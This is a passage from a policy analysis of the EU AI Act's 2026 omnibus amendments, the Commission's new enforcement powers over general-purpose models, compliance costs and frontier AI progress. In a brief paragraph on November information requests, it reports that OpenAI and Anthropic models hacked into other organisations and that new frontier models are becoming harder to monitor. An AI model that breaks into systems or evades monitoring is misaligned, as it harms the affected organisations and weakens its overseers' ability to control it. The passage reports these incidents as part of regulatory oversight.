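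The Commission estimated that its new supervisory tasks and a planned EU-level testing scheme would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. Without the other 38, the added work could leave the AI Office with less time for models.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. The Commission proposed six extra months for systems already on the market, but legislators allowed four. Systems launched since 2 August 2026 get no extra time.

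Legislators also added a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market systems designed to produce nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Recital 12 says the ban should not stop providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

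The Commission's promise in the proposal to prepare guidance on the Act's research exemptions could eventually matter more for frontier development. Companies had asked how the exemptions work in practice. The Commission gave medicines and medical devices as examples, but the same exemptions are central to the dispute over models that laboratories use only internally.

### Deregulation, or only a delay?

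The omnibus can reasonably be seen as deregulation under pressure. American officials and companies had attacked the Act, European industry had joined them, and the Commission then reopened the law, which was barely a year old, without an impact assessment. The delay also has lasting effects, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before the new deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling more units of the same type. The extra sixteen months therefore allow more systems onto the market that may never have to meet the requirements, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

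But legislators kept companies' duty to support AI literacy among their staff, which the Commission had wanted to turn into a task for governments. They also kept a simplified form of a registration duty that the Commission had proposed to delete.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the omnibus from the opposite direction. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy Brussels time. She is largely right about the core requirements, which remain in place, but "cosmetic" is too strong. The omnibus removes machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules, for example, and requires the Commission to limit requirements that duplicate other product safety laws.

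Whether the extra time will help depends on the standards. Parliament's research service found that the first came out in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again, and the same companies would then have good reason to ask for another delay.

Neither criticism has much to do with frontier models. The omnibus hardly paused anything for model providers, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations not to mistake it for a broad pause.

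### The appetite for loosening the model rules

The omnibus gave legislators a good opportunity to weaken the model duties, or at least delay the fines. Europe's best-known model developer had asked for a pause, some governments were sympathetic, and the Act was open for amendment until days before fines could begin. Legislators still left the duties and dates alone, which suggests there was little political will to loosen them.

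It was a fairly easy test, though. By November 2025 the duties already applied, so a pause would have meant suspending existing law. Most of the leading Western developers had also signed the Code by then. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, so no company could point to a penalty or a blocked release. Legislators were also short of time, and a fight over models could have made them miss the August deadline.

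The letter's signatories also hoped to simplify the model rules through the "digital fitness check", the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. That remained possible after the omnibus.

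## Enforcement, European releases and the pace of frontier AI (August to December 2026)

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office could only ask providers for information and could not make them answer.

### From a request to a fine

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the new powers as a sequence designed to escalate, starting with a request for documents or information. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, what it wants to know and the deadline for replying.

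If the answers don't settle whether the company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations that investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and anything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off its logs so that the company can't monitor the evaluators' work. Laboratories guard their weights closely, so they may well mind such access more than a moderate fine.

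Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a provider to comply with its basic duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article's term for these measures is "requests", a provider that ignores one risks a fine. A provider can avoid a request by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

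Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding information and refusing access, but Article 101 applies the same ceiling to all these violations.

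Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The procedural rules also contain a much faster route, in force since 10 August. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law.

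The power to block market access comes closest to a legal stop, but it applies only to the European market. A laboratory barred from selling a model there could keep training it and selling it in America. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't expressly grant that power, and whether the Commission has it probably depends on the dispute over whether the Act covers models that are not yet on the market.

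### The first four months

The European Commission called technical dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and said that it might use formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and concerned safety, security and training methods. The Commission did not name the recipients. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

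Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. He had found the AI Office very cooperative before August, but it now seemed to expect companies to have used the year to prepare their documents.

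In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents. Both companies had disclosed in July that their models had hacked into other organisations, and had told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

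By early December there was no public sign of a formal evaluation, an order or a fine under the model rules. The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way. But in a November open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society and two other advocacy groups asked the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", which suggests it had not yet gone beyond those requests. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their compute and test results.

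Staffing may be part of the explanation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 of the AI Office's 140 or more staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission then announced 38 more staff (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). It had said it would need exactly 38 extra posts for its new tasks under the omnibus, so some of the new staff may supervise chatbots and online platforms. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff on general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

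The absence of fines in the first four months is weak evidence that the AI Office is lenient. Christoph compares the Office's enforcement with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission had more staff for that work than it has for AI models.

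### What compliance costs

Even if the law doesn't stop training, it could slow it by diverting money and staff from research. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats estimates that the Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. Both figures concern AI systems rather than general-purpose models, and the first dates from 2021, before the Act had a chapter on those models. They are therefore very weak evidence of the cost of complying with Articles 53 and 55.

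The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of compliance per model under a stricter draft of the Act from the European Parliament. It used San Francisco salaries and assumed an extra team of five people for each model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's upper threshold, it estimated about €644,000 for internal evaluations, €410,000 for external ones and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is roughly €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of an estimated €2 billion investment in the model.

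The Future Society was campaigning for stricter rules and called its calculations back-of-the-envelope. It did not price security, copyright work or incident reporting separately, and it assumed that laboratories already had teams testing their models for dangerous behaviour. The estimate could easily be several times too low, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the cost mattered to a frontier laboratory.

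Christoph puts 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion, which implies that Google's parent company has a turnover of more than €300 billion. The table uses Alphabet as an example, with these round figures and The Future Society's investment estimate. It also includes a row in which compliance costs twenty times The Future Society's estimate.

| Item | Amount | Share of turnover | Share of investment in the model |
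|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €9 billion | 3% | 450% |
| Investment in one model at 10^26 FLOP | €2 billion | 0.7% | 100% |
| Compliance, at twenty times the estimate | €28 million | 0.009% | 1.4% |
| Compliance, as estimated in 2023 | €1.4 million | 0.0005% | 0.07% |

Even the higher compliance cost is about a three-hundredth of the maximum fine, so a company that sees a real chance of a large fine should pay for compliance and keep training. The maximum fine would be more than four times the cost of the model, but a company can avoid it by complying, and the Commission must keep any fine proportionate to the infringement.

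Time is a more plausible source of delay than money. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations would take three months for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, or just over five months at 10^26. A laboratory that did all these evaluations after training, and only because of the Act, would delay its release by that long. Doing most of the work during training, as the Code allows, might nearly eliminate the delay.

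### Lost sales and copied laws

A laboratory could also lose European revenue that would have paid for its next model. Suppose it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU and delays a new model there by three months. If every European customer stopped paying during the delay, it would lose 5 per cent of a year's revenue. Most would presumably keep paying for the previous model, so the loss would be much smaller. Leaving the EU for good would cost the laboratory 20 per cent of its revenue every year, far more than compliance or a single maximum fine. The threat of losing the market therefore gives companies much more reason to comply than to slow development.

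The law could have a larger effect if other governments copied it, because laboratories could then no longer escape its duties by staying out of Europe. The EU is trying to bring this about. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections in November, and Virkkunen is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Nothing binding has come of this yet. Governments that copied the present duties would also impose the same fairly modest costs. Development would slow markedly only if other governments adopted something stricter, such as a licence for large training runs, and the AI Act would then be at most a distant cause.

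### When models reach Europeans

The best-documented recent delay involved Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a trip. Meta launched it in the United States in September 2026, in Britain on 24 November and in the EU on 7 December, the date of Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026). EU users therefore waited between ten and fourteen weeks.

The AI Act does not apply in Britain, yet Muse launched there only 13 days before it launched in the EU. This suggests that the Act was not the main cause of the EU's wait, even though Meta had refused to sign the Code and had warned that the EU's rules would hold back releases. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had been clear with Meta before the launch about the company's duties under data-protection law, particularly people's ability to understand and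 control how Muse uses their data. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme. An agent that handles people's messages and bookings would raise similar questions under the EU's own data-protection law, the GDPR.

The British date isn't a perfect control. Meta could have had different reasons to wait in the UK and the EU, and translation could explain the 13 days just as easily as law. A company of Meta's size also has to consider competition law, and McNeil mentions very large recent EU antitrust fines on American technology companies. The available evidence doesn't link the delay to the AI Act.

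A delay to the agent does not necessarily delay the model inside it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, to developers in October and planned to use it in the agent's paid tier. Constantin thought that Meta's duties in Europe would depend on whether it published the weights. Publishing them matters less if Muse Wonder is a model with systemic risk, because the open-source exemption would not apply.

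Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an even weaker example. In the spring of 2026, EU institutions worried that they had no access to the model, which can find and exploit weaknesses in software, while companies elsewhere were already using it. IAPP noted that OpenAI had also restricted one of its models to a limited number of organisations. Developers have security reasons to restrict such models regardless of the AI Act. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos.

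Better evidence would be a list of release dates in the United States, Britain and the EU for many models released before and after August 2025, with the company's stated reason for each gap. No such list appears to exist, so the Act may have caused short delays that nobody has counted, particularly for minor models or for features that companies quietly leave out of their European versions.

### European developers

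Compliance costs small developers a larger share of their investment. The Future Society estimates that the share rises from 0.07 per cent for a model at 10^26 FLOP to 1.34 per cent for one at 10^24, because the documentation costs the same for both. The higher figure overstates the burden under the final law, which requires systemic-risk evaluations only in the top tier. Documentation alone would cost about 0.6 per cent, and developers can avoid part of that by releasing their models as open source.

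The maximum fine is also a larger share of turnover for a small company. For any provider with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is €15 million instead of 3 per cent of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15 per cent of a year's revenue, five times Alphabet's maximum rate. The Commission would have to keep an actual fine proportionate, but investors may still notice the ceiling.

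None of this is evidence that the Act has slowed Mistral or any other European developer. McNeil describes the EU as a distant third in AI behind the United States and China, but it was behind well before the duties began. In December 2023 The Future Society counted six private companies with models above 10^24 FLOP, and none was European. Agence Europe reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament wanted investment in European alternatives to models such as Mythos, which suggests that its members saw a shortage of money as at least part of the problem. The November letter argued that full enforcement would even benefit European companies. That could be true if enforcement mostly burdened their American rivals, but there is no data yet to test the claim.

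### The worldwide pace

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. That was above the earlier trend and the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The frontier was therefore advancing at least as fast fifteen months after the duties began as it had before.

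This makes a large slowdown very unlikely. At 14 points a year, the index should rise by about 17 or 18 points in fifteen months. If the Act had halved that pace, the best models would score about nine points lower, a gap Epoch would have noticed.

The trend could not reveal a small effect, however. If the Act had slowed progress by 5 per cent, the loss over the same period would be less than one point, which is too small to detect when Fable 5.2 alone raised the record by five. The trend also can't show how fast AI would have advanced without the Act. Spending on chips grew over the same period and AI took over more of the laboratories' research, which could have hidden a modest slowdown from regulation. The trend also leaves out models that laboratories delayed or never trained, because they have no scores.

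In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. The Commission had to work out what this meant for European users, and warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The suspension lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to an October article in *Lawfare*. Those 19 days restricted Europeans' access to frontier models more than anything the Commission is known to have done in the first four months it had the power to do so. But the order interrupted only access to finished models, and Anthropic set Epoch's record with Fable 5.2 a little over four months after the suspension ended.
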